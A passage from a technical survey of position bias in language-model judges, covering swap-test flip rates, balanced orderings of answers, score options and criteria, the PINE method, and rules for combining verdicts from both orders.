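| GPT-oss 120B | Aug 2025 | 0.052 | 0.115 |
| Minimax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 0.123 | 0.164 |
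| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 0.096 | 0.227 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| Mean of all 17 | | 0.099 | 0.173 |

Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, where the same model wrote both answers and the error is subtle. For ten of them, the rate rose by at least half. Only one answer in a JudgeBench pair is correct, so if the judge always names a winner, exactly one of the two verdicts in each flip is wrong. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 0.38, so at least 19% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong.

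Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on only seven or eight of the 350 pairs when the order was swapped. Their results over three repeated runs imply that two identical runs would disagree on roughly 2% and 3% of pairs, respectively, so random variation alone could explain these changes. It could not explain the 38% of pairs on which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict after a swap, because its identical runs disagreed on at most about 12%.

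Typical flip rates on MT-Bench fell from 20–40% in the earlier study to 10% in the 2026 study, but the drop may not reflect steady progress, because the pairs and the test setup also changed. Llama 3.3 70B, which was tested in both studies, flipped on 20% of pairs in the first and 7.7% in the second, although the model had not improved. Comparisons within the 2026 study are fairer, and there the lowest rates belong to new, expensive models. GLM-5 and GPT-5.4-mini are also recent, but their rates were not among the lowest.

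### Net-bias figures that conflict with the flip rates

Norman and colleagues also report each judge's net position bias on MT-Bench. Under forced choice, this bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, but the reported figures exceed that limit for nine of the 17 judges. For example, Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of pairs, so its limit is about 0.095, but its reported bias is 0.192.

MT-Bench allowed ties, which could explain some of this. Ties can push the share of verdicts won by the answer shown first below the forced-choice limit, but never above it. For ties to explain Qwen's figure, that share would have to be only 30.8%, and the judge would have to call a tie in both orders on at least a fifth of pairs. That would be a high rate of ties for a judge that agreed with humans on 81% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

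The bias and the flip rate also came from separate runs, but Qwen repeated its verdicts so reliably that a second run is unlikely to have doubled its bias.

A missing factor of one half would fit the numbers better. If the column shows the full difference between first-place and second-place flips, the limit is the flip rate itself. Only four judges then exceed that limit, by at most 0.006, a gap that separate runs could easily produce. This is a guess based on the pattern, and until it is checked against the raw verdicts, the flip rates are the safer evidence.

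### Three judges on the same pairs

Comparing judges across studies confuses differences between the judges with differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by giving three judges the same 1,000 pairs of SummEval summaries and the same prompt, which allowed ties and asked for a single-letter answer.

| Judge | Verdict changed with order | First place twice | Second place twice | Tie in one order only |
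|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

These differences must come from the judge, since nothing else varied. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 92 pairs, and almost all its full flips favored whichever item came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more consistent, and its flips were more evenly split between first and second place.

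Even so, a judge that is strongly biased in one test can be much less biased in another. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on only 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 16% of JudgeBench pairs. The summaries used by Zhang and colleagues may have been harder to tell apart. The prompt may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues left no room for an explanation, while the records from Norman and colleagues include the judges' written reasoning. An evaluator who wants to use this model to compare summaries should run a swap test with the prompt they plan to use rather than rely on either set of figures.

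### Quality gap, task and length

Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression to find out what predicts order effects. This method adds and removes variables in search of a small set that predicts the outcome well. The judge, the task and the gap in quality between the two answers all helped predict order effects. The researchers chose the variables after collecting the judgments, so the results suggest possible causes but don't prove them.

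**Quality gap.** Every judge was least consistent when the two competing models were about equally good, and became more consistent as the difference in quality grew. Part of this pattern follows from the definition of the gap, which is the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, with each inconsistent pair counted as half a win. Under this definition, the measured gap can be large only if the judge is consistent. For example, if a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the other 40% contribute exactly 20 percentage points to the win rate, which must therefore lie between 20% and 80%.

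The 2023 experiment with Vicuna avoids this circularity because the quality gap came from the choice of opponent. GPT-4's verdicts still conflicted far less often when the opponent was weaker, so the effect of the quality gap is real, though the regression may exaggerate it.

Disagreement between judges can help identify difficult pairs. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. Shi and colleagues expect order effects to be most common on the pairs that split the judges, so an evaluator who already has verdicts from several judges can choose those pairs for a swap test.

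A judge's consistency can vary by task. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions but less consistent on the other tasks, which a ranking by average consistency would hide.

The length of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had little influence on order effects. Average answer length helped to predict which position a judge favored, but removing it made the regression only slightly worse. The analysis used averages, so it could have missed an effect in individual pairs, such as those where one answer is much longer than the other.

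### Model size

Small judges tend to be more sensitive to order, and size can also change which place they favor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, ran judges of several sizes on RewardBench, once with the correct answer always first and once with it always second. Half the difference between the two accuracies is the net position bias, positive when the judge favors the first place. These are the results for Qwen 1.5, an open-weight family:

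| Size (parameters) | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Net position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 36.3% | 66.2% | −0.15 |
| 4 billion | 29.5% | 76.6% | −0.24 |
| 7 billion | 61.4% | 59.6% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 74.2% | 74.8% | 0.00 |
| 72 billion | 79.6% | 69.5% | +0.05 |
| 110 billion | 87.2% | 75.7% | +0.06 |

The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy changed by 47 percentage points when the order was swapped, so its verdict must have flipped on at least 47% of pairs. The two smallest models favored the second position, and the two largest favored the first. The models in between had almost no net bias, but their individual verdicts may still have been unstable, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

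Above a certain size, the benefit of more parameters is less clear. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of three Llama judges, but Llama-3.3-70B was more consistent than the larger Llama-3.1-405B on both benchmarks. The 70B model was the newer release, so better training may have outweighed the difference in size.

### Reasoning before the verdict

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that position bias barely affects newer models that can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The study tested only question answering, not judging.

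In the main experiment, eight models answered multiple-choice questions with the correct option always at A, then always at B, and so on. The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap for six of the eight, for example from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 and slightly widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2.

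The claim of near-immunity rests on tests of the long-reasoning mode in only two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The mode made DeepSeek-V3.2 less sensitive to position. DeepSeek-V4 was already so steady on multiple-choice questions that it had little room to improve. Both models also became steadier when they had to find an answer in one of 20 documents.

Long reasoning may help judges too. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with long reasoning, and attributed about two thirds of the cases to comparing conflicting documents or picking out the relevant one. A judge also has to compare texts. But a multiple-choice question has a correct answer that the model can work out and then look for among the options, wherever it appears. Judging mathematics or code is similar. A judge choosing between two good short stories has no such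 answer to work out, so reasoning may help it much less.

Evidence from actual judges is mixed on whether reasoning reduces order effects. In the study by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was as consistent as GPT-4o on MT-Bench, at 76%, and slightly more consistent on DevBench. In the 2026 tests, GPT-oss 120B flipped on 11.5% of JudgeBench pairs with its reasoning unrestricted, while Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 2.2% without extended reasoning. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. An evaluator can isolate it by running one judge on the same swapped pairs with reasoning on and off.

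### Where order enters the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which build up a representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens. This step is called attention. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i

where q and k are vectors computed from the tokens, d is their length, and the sum runs over all tokens m up to and including i. Wang and colleagues point out that order enters this calculation in two ways:

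- **Causal attention** is the rule that a token can use only itself and earlier tokens. When a judge reads answer X and then answer Y, its representation of Y can take X into account, but its representation of X cannot take Y into account. Swapping the answers reverses this.
- **Position embeddings** tell the model where each token stands. The most common type, rotary embedding, changes q and k according to position in a way that tends to weaken attention between distant tokens.

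The other operations in a transformer treat each token separately, so they do not introduce order effects of their own.

Causal attention and rotary embedding tend to have opposite effects. When Llama-3-8B had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, causal attention generally favored documents near the beginning and rotary embedding favored those near the end. This could explain why some judges favor the first answer and others the second, but it doesn't predict which effect will be stronger in a given judge.

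### Removing the cause with PINE

If this explanation is right, changing both parts of the calculation should remove the order effect. Wang and colleagues did this with a method called PINE, short for position-invariant inference. It needs no further training and changes how the model processes the prompt:

1. Each answer's tokens can attend to the other answer as well as their own. Within each answer the normal word order still applies.
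2. The model calculates how strongly each part of the text attends to each answer before any position information is added, and adjusts the result for the answer's length.
3. These scores replace the order in the prompt. While the model processes one answer, it treats that answer as the last. When it writes the verdict, it treats the answer with the higher score as the nearer one.

PINE applies these changes in every layer. If a layer's input doesn't depend on the order of the answers, neither does its output. The same then holds for each later layer, so swapping the answers cannot change the verdict.

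A perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, PINE beat ordinary judging with randomly ordered answers for all nine models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. But the random-order baseline looks too low, because its accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. Llama-3-70B scored 87.8% with the correct answer first and 80.3% with it second, which averages to about 84%, but its reported score with random order was 78.9%. Four of the nine models scored lower with random order than in either fixed order, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

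PINE's mean gain is about 3.6 points when measured against the average of the two fixed orders, much smaller than the headline figures. Eight of the nine models still improve. Llama-3-70B gains 3.6 points, while Llama-3-8B's gain is close to zero. The exception is Qwen-1.5-72B, which loses almost 7 points.

An older method also removes the order effect, by blocking attention between the two answers and giving them the same positions. With this method, Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% on the reasoning pairs, compared with 73.4% under PINE. Separating the answers this way is a poor remedy, apparently because the judge needs attention between them to compare them well.

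PINE takes about twice as long as ordinary judging and requires access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models do not offer. Judging each pair in both orders takes about as long as PINE and works with any judge.

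## Permuting lists of answers, score options and criteria

Two answers have only two orders, so a single swap covers both. Three answers have six orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. The score options and criteria in a rubric can be reordered too. In practice, an evaluator has to pick a few orderings and know what they leave untested.

### Choosing the orderings

A list of n items has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) thought testing all of them would take too much computation and used n cyclic rotations instead. Each rotation moves the first item to the end, so every item appears once in each position across the n orderings. Other sets of n orderings with this property corrected their models' biases about equally well.

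Xu and colleagues add the rotations of the reversed list. For a five-point scale this gives ten orderings:

| Forward rotation | Mirror image |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 1 5 4 3 2 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 2 1 5 4 3 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 4 3 2 1 5 |

Each score appears in each position exactly twice. The mirror images also ensure that each score comes before each other score in exactly five of the ten orderings. The forward rotations alone don't achieve this, since 1 comes before 2 in four of the five.

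The set does not balance which scores are adjacent. Scores 1 and 2 are adjacent in eight of the ten orderings, as are 5 and 1, but 1 and 3 never are. In random orderings, any two scores would be adjacent 40% of the time. This is probably harmless for score options, and a scale may be easier to follow when consecutive scores stay together. It could matter more for a list of answers. If a mediocre answer looks better right after a poor one, and follows one in the original list, it keeps that advantage in four of the five forward rotations.

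Statisticians met this problem in experiments that give several treatments in sequence, where one treatment can affect the result of the next. A 1949 paper, *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, describes designs that balance both the position of each treatment and which treatment comes immediately before it. For n treatments, these designs take n orderings when n is even and 2n when n is odd, so five answers need ten orderings, the same number as above. One such set starts with 1 2 5 3 4. Adding 1 to every number, with 5 becoming 1, gives 2 3 1 4 5, and repeating this step three more times completes the first five orderings. Reversing each of them gives the other five. Each answer then comes immediately after each other answer exactly twice. R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a function that builds these sets.

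Random orderings balance each item's position and neighbours only on average. In ten random orderings of five items, a given item has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never coming first. If the evaluator draws new orderings for every question, these imbalances tend to even out over the whole test, though not within a single question.

### Lists of answers

Shi and colleagues extended their swap test to lists of three answers. They formed three lists from nine chatbots and had four judges pick the best answer to each MT-Bench question, with the answers shown in three rotated orders. A judge counted as consistent on a question only if it picked the same answer all three times.

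Raw consistency is not comparable between pairs and triples. A judge that picks at random, with no tie option, is consistent on half of all pairs but on only 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9 of triples. The last two columns below adjust for this chance consistency as Cohen's kappa does.

| Judge | Pairs | Triples | Pairs, adjusted | Triples, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
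| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

All four judges look worse on triples before the adjustment, but only GPT-3.5-Turbo looks clearly worse after it. That judge also failed to give a usable verdict on 12% of the lists. The adjustment is crude because the list prompt offered a tie option, which would lower the chance rate to 1 in 16 if the judge used all four replies equally often, and because the pairs and triples involved different match-ups of chatbots.

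Three of the four judges also had a positive preference fairness score on lists, but at least part of this apparent preference for later places comes from how the score is defined. On lists, it compares the first place with all the others combined, so a judge that changed its verdict at random would choose a later place two times out of three.

A judge's net preference for a position can be small even in longer lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 rankings of five answers. The answer in the most favoured position was ranked first 22.4% of the time and the answer in the least favoured position 17.9%, compared with an even share of 20%. As with pairs, we can't tell from these figures how many rankings would have changed if the answers had been in a different order.

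Judging a list in several orders can also make the final choice more accurate. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick the most factually reliable of four answers to 300 questions. Combining seven orderings raised accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 86.3% to 89.7% for Claude. These headline figures come from three runs of seven orderings each, so they compare 21 calls with one. A separate control used the same number of calls for repeated and reordered lists:

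| Judge | Calls per question | Same order every time | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 86.7% | 88.0% |

For GPT-5.4, using different orders gained eight to ten questions over repeating the same order, and three orderings did as well as seven. For Claude, the gain was only two to four questions, which could easily be chance. Seven orderings also cannot put each of four answers in each place equally often, whereas four or eight can.

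### Score options in a rubric

Position bias is harder to detect with score options than with answers. If most answers deserve a 4 and the rubric runs from 1 to 5, an unbiased judge will often choose the fourth option. The ten rotations solve this problem because each score appears in each position twice. A judge that gives the same score regardless of order therefore chooses each position exactly 20% of the time.

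Xu and colleagues ran this test on six open-weight judges at temperature 0 and did not include the latest closed models. They used four datasets: 320 chatbot answers each from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, 400 SummEval summaries with four criteria each, and 96 human-written stories from HANNA with six criteria each. Each judge wrote feedback and then gave a score for one criterion at a time. It scored every item ten times in each of three conditions: the ten balanced rotations, ten random orderings, and the usual order from 1 to 5 repeated.

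To check whether a judge chose some places too often, they used a chi-square test. If the judge makes N choices among n places and chooses place k a total of Oₖ times, then

χ² = Σ (Oₖ − N/n)² / (N/n)

With five places, a value above 9.49 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chi-square grows with the number of choices, so they compared the strength of the bias with Cramér's V, which does not:

V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1)))

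V is 0 when the judge chooses all places equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same place.

The strongest bias was Gemma-3-27B's on SummEval, where it chose the option listed last 31.4% of the time and the option listed first 11.5%. SummEval has 1,600 items, counting each criterion separately, so N is 16,000. Chi-square was 1,691.7, and V is √(1,691.7 / 64,000), or about 0.16. At least 11% of the judge's scores would have to change for each position to be chosen 20% of the time, so the bias is larger than V may suggest.

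| Judge | HANNA: first place | HANNA: last place | SummEval: first place | SummEval: last place | Mean V, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.080 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.019 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.042 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.069 |
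| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.114 |

Given the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last. On these two datasets, every result was significant except GPT-OSS-120B's on HANNA. The significance test is conservative if a judge's scores vary only at random, because balanced orderings spread the chosen positions more evenly than independent choices would.

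The number of score options also matters. For five of the six judges, V was lowest with three or five options and higher with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, V was 0.172 with two options, equivalent to a split of about 59 to 41 between the two positions. Xu and colleagues report that this judge's V roughly doubled, from 0.114 with five options to 0.220 with nine, but the nine-option average covers only HANNA and SummEval. On those two datasets, the judge's chi-square values give an average V of about 0.147 with five options, so the increase is closer to 50%.

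Rewording the prompt did not remove the bias. To compare prompts, Xu and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of choosing a score is proportional to

exp(γ + β + α)

where γ describes how well the score fits the item, β how much the judge favours that score in general, and α how much it favours the place. The standard deviation of α across places measures the bias. It was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, enough to double the odds of an option that moves to a place one standard deviation better, and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B.

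With the ordinary prompt, the average standard deviation was 0.377. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options barely changed it (0.373), and asking for a step-by-step check lowered it only to 0.347. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list raised it to 0.455. Adding worked reference points at both ends of the scale helped most, reducing it to 0.249. Higher temperatures made no difference. More reasoning had an uneven effect. GPT-OSS-20B's chi-square on HANNA fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

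### Reversing what the numbers mean

In the rotations, each number keeps its description. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the descriptions instead, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted each score s back to the ordinary scale as 6 − s and compared the result with the judge's score under the ordinary rubric. They also ran the ordinary rubric twice to measure how often the judge repeated its score.

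Accounting for this baseline changes the ranking of the judges. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time on the ordinary rubric, and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time. After the reversal, Gemma gave the same score on 80.8% of items and GPT-5.4 on 81.9%. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, though the two look about equally robust if the baseline is ignored. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement after the reversal was below the baseline in 34 of 35 combinations.

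Bias toward particular numbers is only one possible explanation for these losses. If the rubric still lists the numbers from 1 to 5, reversing their meanings also moves the description of an excellent answer from last place to first. A judge biased toward a position in the list would then score the same answer inconsistently, even if it had no bias toward particular numbers. The reversed scale is also unusual, so a judge may sometimes misread it.

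Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of an option's label and its position in multiple-choice questions. They measured how much GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct option. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters and 5.1 with shuffled letters, but only 1.0 when they removed the letters. Most of this model's bias was therefore a preference for certain letters. Some other models still clearly favoured certain positions when the letters were removed. An evaluator who rotates answers under fixed labels doesn't need to separate the two effects, since every answer gets every label and every position.

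### How many orderings are enough

Balanced rotations even out the positions, but this doesn't guarantee that the scores agree better with human ratings. Xu and colleagues tested agreement on HANNA and SummEval by averaging the ten scores in each condition and correlating the averages with human ratings. Balanced orderings did significantly better than the fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, raising the correlation by up to 0.083, and never did significantly worse. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to judges with a strong preference for certain positions. However, a stronger bias did not always bring a larger gain. Gemma-3-27B had its strongest bias on SummEval but gained only 0.027 there, while the less biased Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.076 on HANNA.

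Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. The difference in correlation was at most 0.015, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons it was small enough to be due to chance. Exact balance therefore adds little when the goal is a better average score, though it is useful for measuring a position preference.

For judges that improved, three orderings gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that gain, because the repeats are nearly identical at temperature 0.

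Simple averaging would produce almost the same pattern. Suppose each ordering shifts a score by an independent random amount with variance σ². Averaging K orderings reduces this variance to σ²/K, so the share of the ten-ordering reduction that K orderings achieve is

(1 − 1/K) / (1 − 1/10)

This is 74% for three orderings and 89% for five. In the pooled results, balanced sets of three and five orderings achieved 70% and 87% of the gain. The close match suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging out order-related noise rather than from removing a consistent preference for one position, and that using more than five orderings is rarely worthwhile.

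Using a single random order can make scores worse. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges with score descriptions in ascending, descending and random order. Reversing the ascending order changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These were comparisons of single runs, so ordinary variation may explain some of the changes. Random order gave a lower rank correlation with benchmark scores than ascending order in 15 of 20 comparisons, and Li and colleagues advise against using it. GPT-4o was an exception, doing slightly better with random order on three of the four datasets. Descending order gave a higher correlation than ascending order in 11 of the 20 comparisons, so neither direction was clearly better.

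The two studies are compatible. Shuffling the scale may add noise to each score, and averaging over several orderings removes much of it. Evaluators should probably keep the scale in order if they can make only one call per item, but they can shuffle it if they can make three or more.

Order has a larger effect on which answer wins. On the three datasets with competing answers, Xu and colleagues ranked the four answers to each prompt by average score. Replacing the fixed order with balanced orderings changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties. In a fixed order at temperature 0, the judge almost always gives an answer the same whole-number score, so answers can easily tie for first.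 Averages over ten orderings are less likely to tie.

### The order of the criteria

When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria is a separate source of bias. Xu and colleagues tested this using prompts that asked for all the scores together, without feedback or descriptions of the individual scores. They rotated the list of criteria in forward and reverse order, which gave 12 orderings for HANNA's six criteria and 8 for SummEval's four. For each criterion, they used a Friedman test, which ranks each text's scores across the criterion's positions in the list and checks whether some positions tend to rank higher.

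A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 judge-criterion combinations. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored the engagement of the HANNA stories 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The largest gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

A judge can have little position bias in one kind of list and much more in the other. GPT-OSS-120B showed little preference for any position among the score options, but moving a criterion changed its mean score by an average of 0.25 points on HANNA and 0.30 on SummEval. Balancing only the order of the score options may therefore leave the scores biased.

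Averaging over criterion orders helped about as often as averaging over score-option orders. Balanced orders significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 0.090 for GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA. Random orders again came close, within 0.02 of the balanced ones in every case.

The alternative is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, which removes criterion order. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method, following earlier advice about halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences the ratings of others. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested four closed models on tasks with images and found that scoring all criteria in one prompt affected the models unevenly.

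With six criteria, scoring a text takes six calls if each criterion has its own prompt, but only three if a combined prompt is run in three random orders. If each separate prompt also lists score options, averaging over three orders of those options raises the total from six calls to 18. A combined prompt that lists score options needs no extra calls, because the evaluator can shuffle the criteria and the options independently in each of the three calls.

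## Combining orders and repeated samples into one score

A swap test produces two verdicts for each pair, and repeated calls produce more. The evaluator has to combine them into one result, and different rules for doing so can give quite different win rates from the same verdicts.

### When the two orders disagree

In the earlier worked example, a judge compared 100 pairs of answers in both orders and changed its verdict on 30 of them, choosing whichever answer came first on 24 and whichever came second on 6. Suppose one model wrote all the X answers, another wrote all the Y answers, and X won 42 of the 70 consistent pairs. X's win rate depends on how the evaluator treats the other 30.

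| Rule | X's wins | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one order only, X first | 42 + 24 of 100 | 66% |
| Use one order only, X second | 42 + 6 of 100 | 48% |
| Drop the 30 pairs | 42 of 70 | 60% |
| Call them ties, each worth half a win | 42 + 15 of 100 | 57% |
| Average the scores from both orders | 42 + 9 + 3 of 100 | 54% |
| Average the probabilities, then choose | 42 + 11 of 100 | 53% |
| Send them to a person | 42 + 10 + 3 of 100 | 55% |

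The last three rules need information that the verdicts don't contain. The table assumes that the average scores favor X on 9 pairs and are equal on 6, that the average probabilities favor X on 11, and that the person prefers X on 10 and calls 6 ties. Depending on the pairs, these rules could give X anywhere from 42% to 72%.

Counting a tie as half a win gives exactly the average of the two single-order win rates, because X wins in one order and loses in the other for each inconsistent pair. *Pinned and Still Unstable* notes that Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two widely used pairwise benchmarks, count ties this way.

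Dropping the pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped exaggerates the winner's lead, compared with counting them as ties. If F is the flip rate, dropping these pairs divides the lead over 50% by 1 − F. At a flip rate of 30%, a lead of 7 points becomes 7/0.7 = 10 points. With two models, the winner stays the same. But if an evaluator compares several models with one baseline, the flip rates will differ, and dropping the flipped pairs can change the ranking.

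The dropped pairs are also not a random sample, since most are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated judge would often be inconsistent on such pairs, so a tie is a reasonable result. A tie is less reasonable when people can see a clear difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared search results with different relevance grades, and the researchers counted any verdict that flipped when the order changed as a tie. Between 24% and over 45% of pairs became ties, depending on the judge. The judges seldom chose the less relevant result in both orders, so when they missed a difference, the rule usually recorded a tie rather than a wrong verdict.

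Averaging scores uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. Suppose the judge gives X an 8 and Y a 7 when X comes first, and gives X a 6 and Y an 8 when Y comes first. X averages 7 and Y averages 7.5, so Y wins. Averaging probabilities works similarly. Sending the pair to a person costs more but adds new information.

### The 2023 calibration experiment

In their 2023 study of Vicuna and ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues also tested whether combining several calls to a judge brings its verdicts closer to human opinion. Three of the researchers labeled each of the 80 questions as a win, tie or loss, and they treated the majority label as correct. The judge gave its scores either before or after explaining its reasoning. When the researchers called the judge several times, they sampled at temperature 1 and averaged the scores.

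| Method | Calls | GPT-4 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 1 | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first | 1 | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, one order | 3 | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, one order | 6 | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three calls in each order | 6 | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The last two rows use the same number of calls, so the difference between them measures the benefit of using both orders. For GPT-4 the gain is 1.6 percentage points, or about one item out of 80. For ChatGPT, which had the stronger position bias, it is 3.1 points, or between two and three items. With 80 items, an accuracy of 62.5% has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so neither gain is convincing by itself. The single-order figures are averaged over 100 random assignments of the order, which reduces the effect of any one assignment, but they still depend on which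 80 questions were used.

For ChatGPT, asking for the explanation first made the largest difference in the table. Combined with averaging three replies, it also reduced the share of conflicting verdicts from 82.5% to 35.0%. ChatGPT's accuracy leveled off or fell slightly beyond three calls per order.

The average human annotator scored 71.7%, but the comparison with GPT-4 favors the humans. Wang and colleagues scored each annotator against a majority that included that annotator's own vote, while GPT-4 had no vote.

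They also tried sending the most divided items to people. To find these items, they calculated the entropy of the six verdicts,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of verdicts for a win, a tie or a loss. Entropy is 0 if all six verdicts agree and 0.69 if they split three to three. Replacing GPT-4's verdict on the top 20% of items with the human majority raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%.

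Most of that gain comes from using the human majority as the answer key, which made all 16 replaced items count as correct. The total rose from 50 correct items to 59, so GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of the 16. Replacing 16 items at random would have corrected about 6, so choosing by entropy gained about three more.

### The expected score

When a judge scores one answer at a time, repeated samples serve another purpose. Liu and colleagues observed that judges tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates. Many texts of different quality then get the same score. Their G-Eval method replaces the single reply with the expected score, which weights each possible score s by its probability p(s):

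E = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a judge gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.10, a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.35. The most likely score is 4, but the expected score is

3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.25

If a second summary has the probabilities for 3 and 5 reversed, its most likely score is also 4, but its expected score is 3.75. The expected score therefore separates two summaries that would tie on their most likely score.

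If the provider returns token probabilities, one call is enough to calculate this. Otherwise the evaluator can average repeated replies, such as the 20 that Liu and colleagues drew from GPT-4 at temperature 1. The standard deviation of the scores in the example is

√(0.10 × 1.25² + 0.55 × 0.25² + 0.35 × 0.75²) = 0.62

so the average of 20 draws has a standard error of 0.62/√20 = 0.14. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.20. Twenty draws would nearly always put the two summaries above in the right order, but they could easily reverse two summaries whose expected scores differ by 0.1. Halving the error takes 80 draws.

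Another substitute is to ask the judge to state a probability in its reply. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The result comes from one dataset, so both are worth checking on the task at hand.

### How ties distort the comparison

Liu and colleagues computed G-Eval's scores on SummEval with and without using probabilities, then compared the two sets by their average correlation with human ratings over four criteria.

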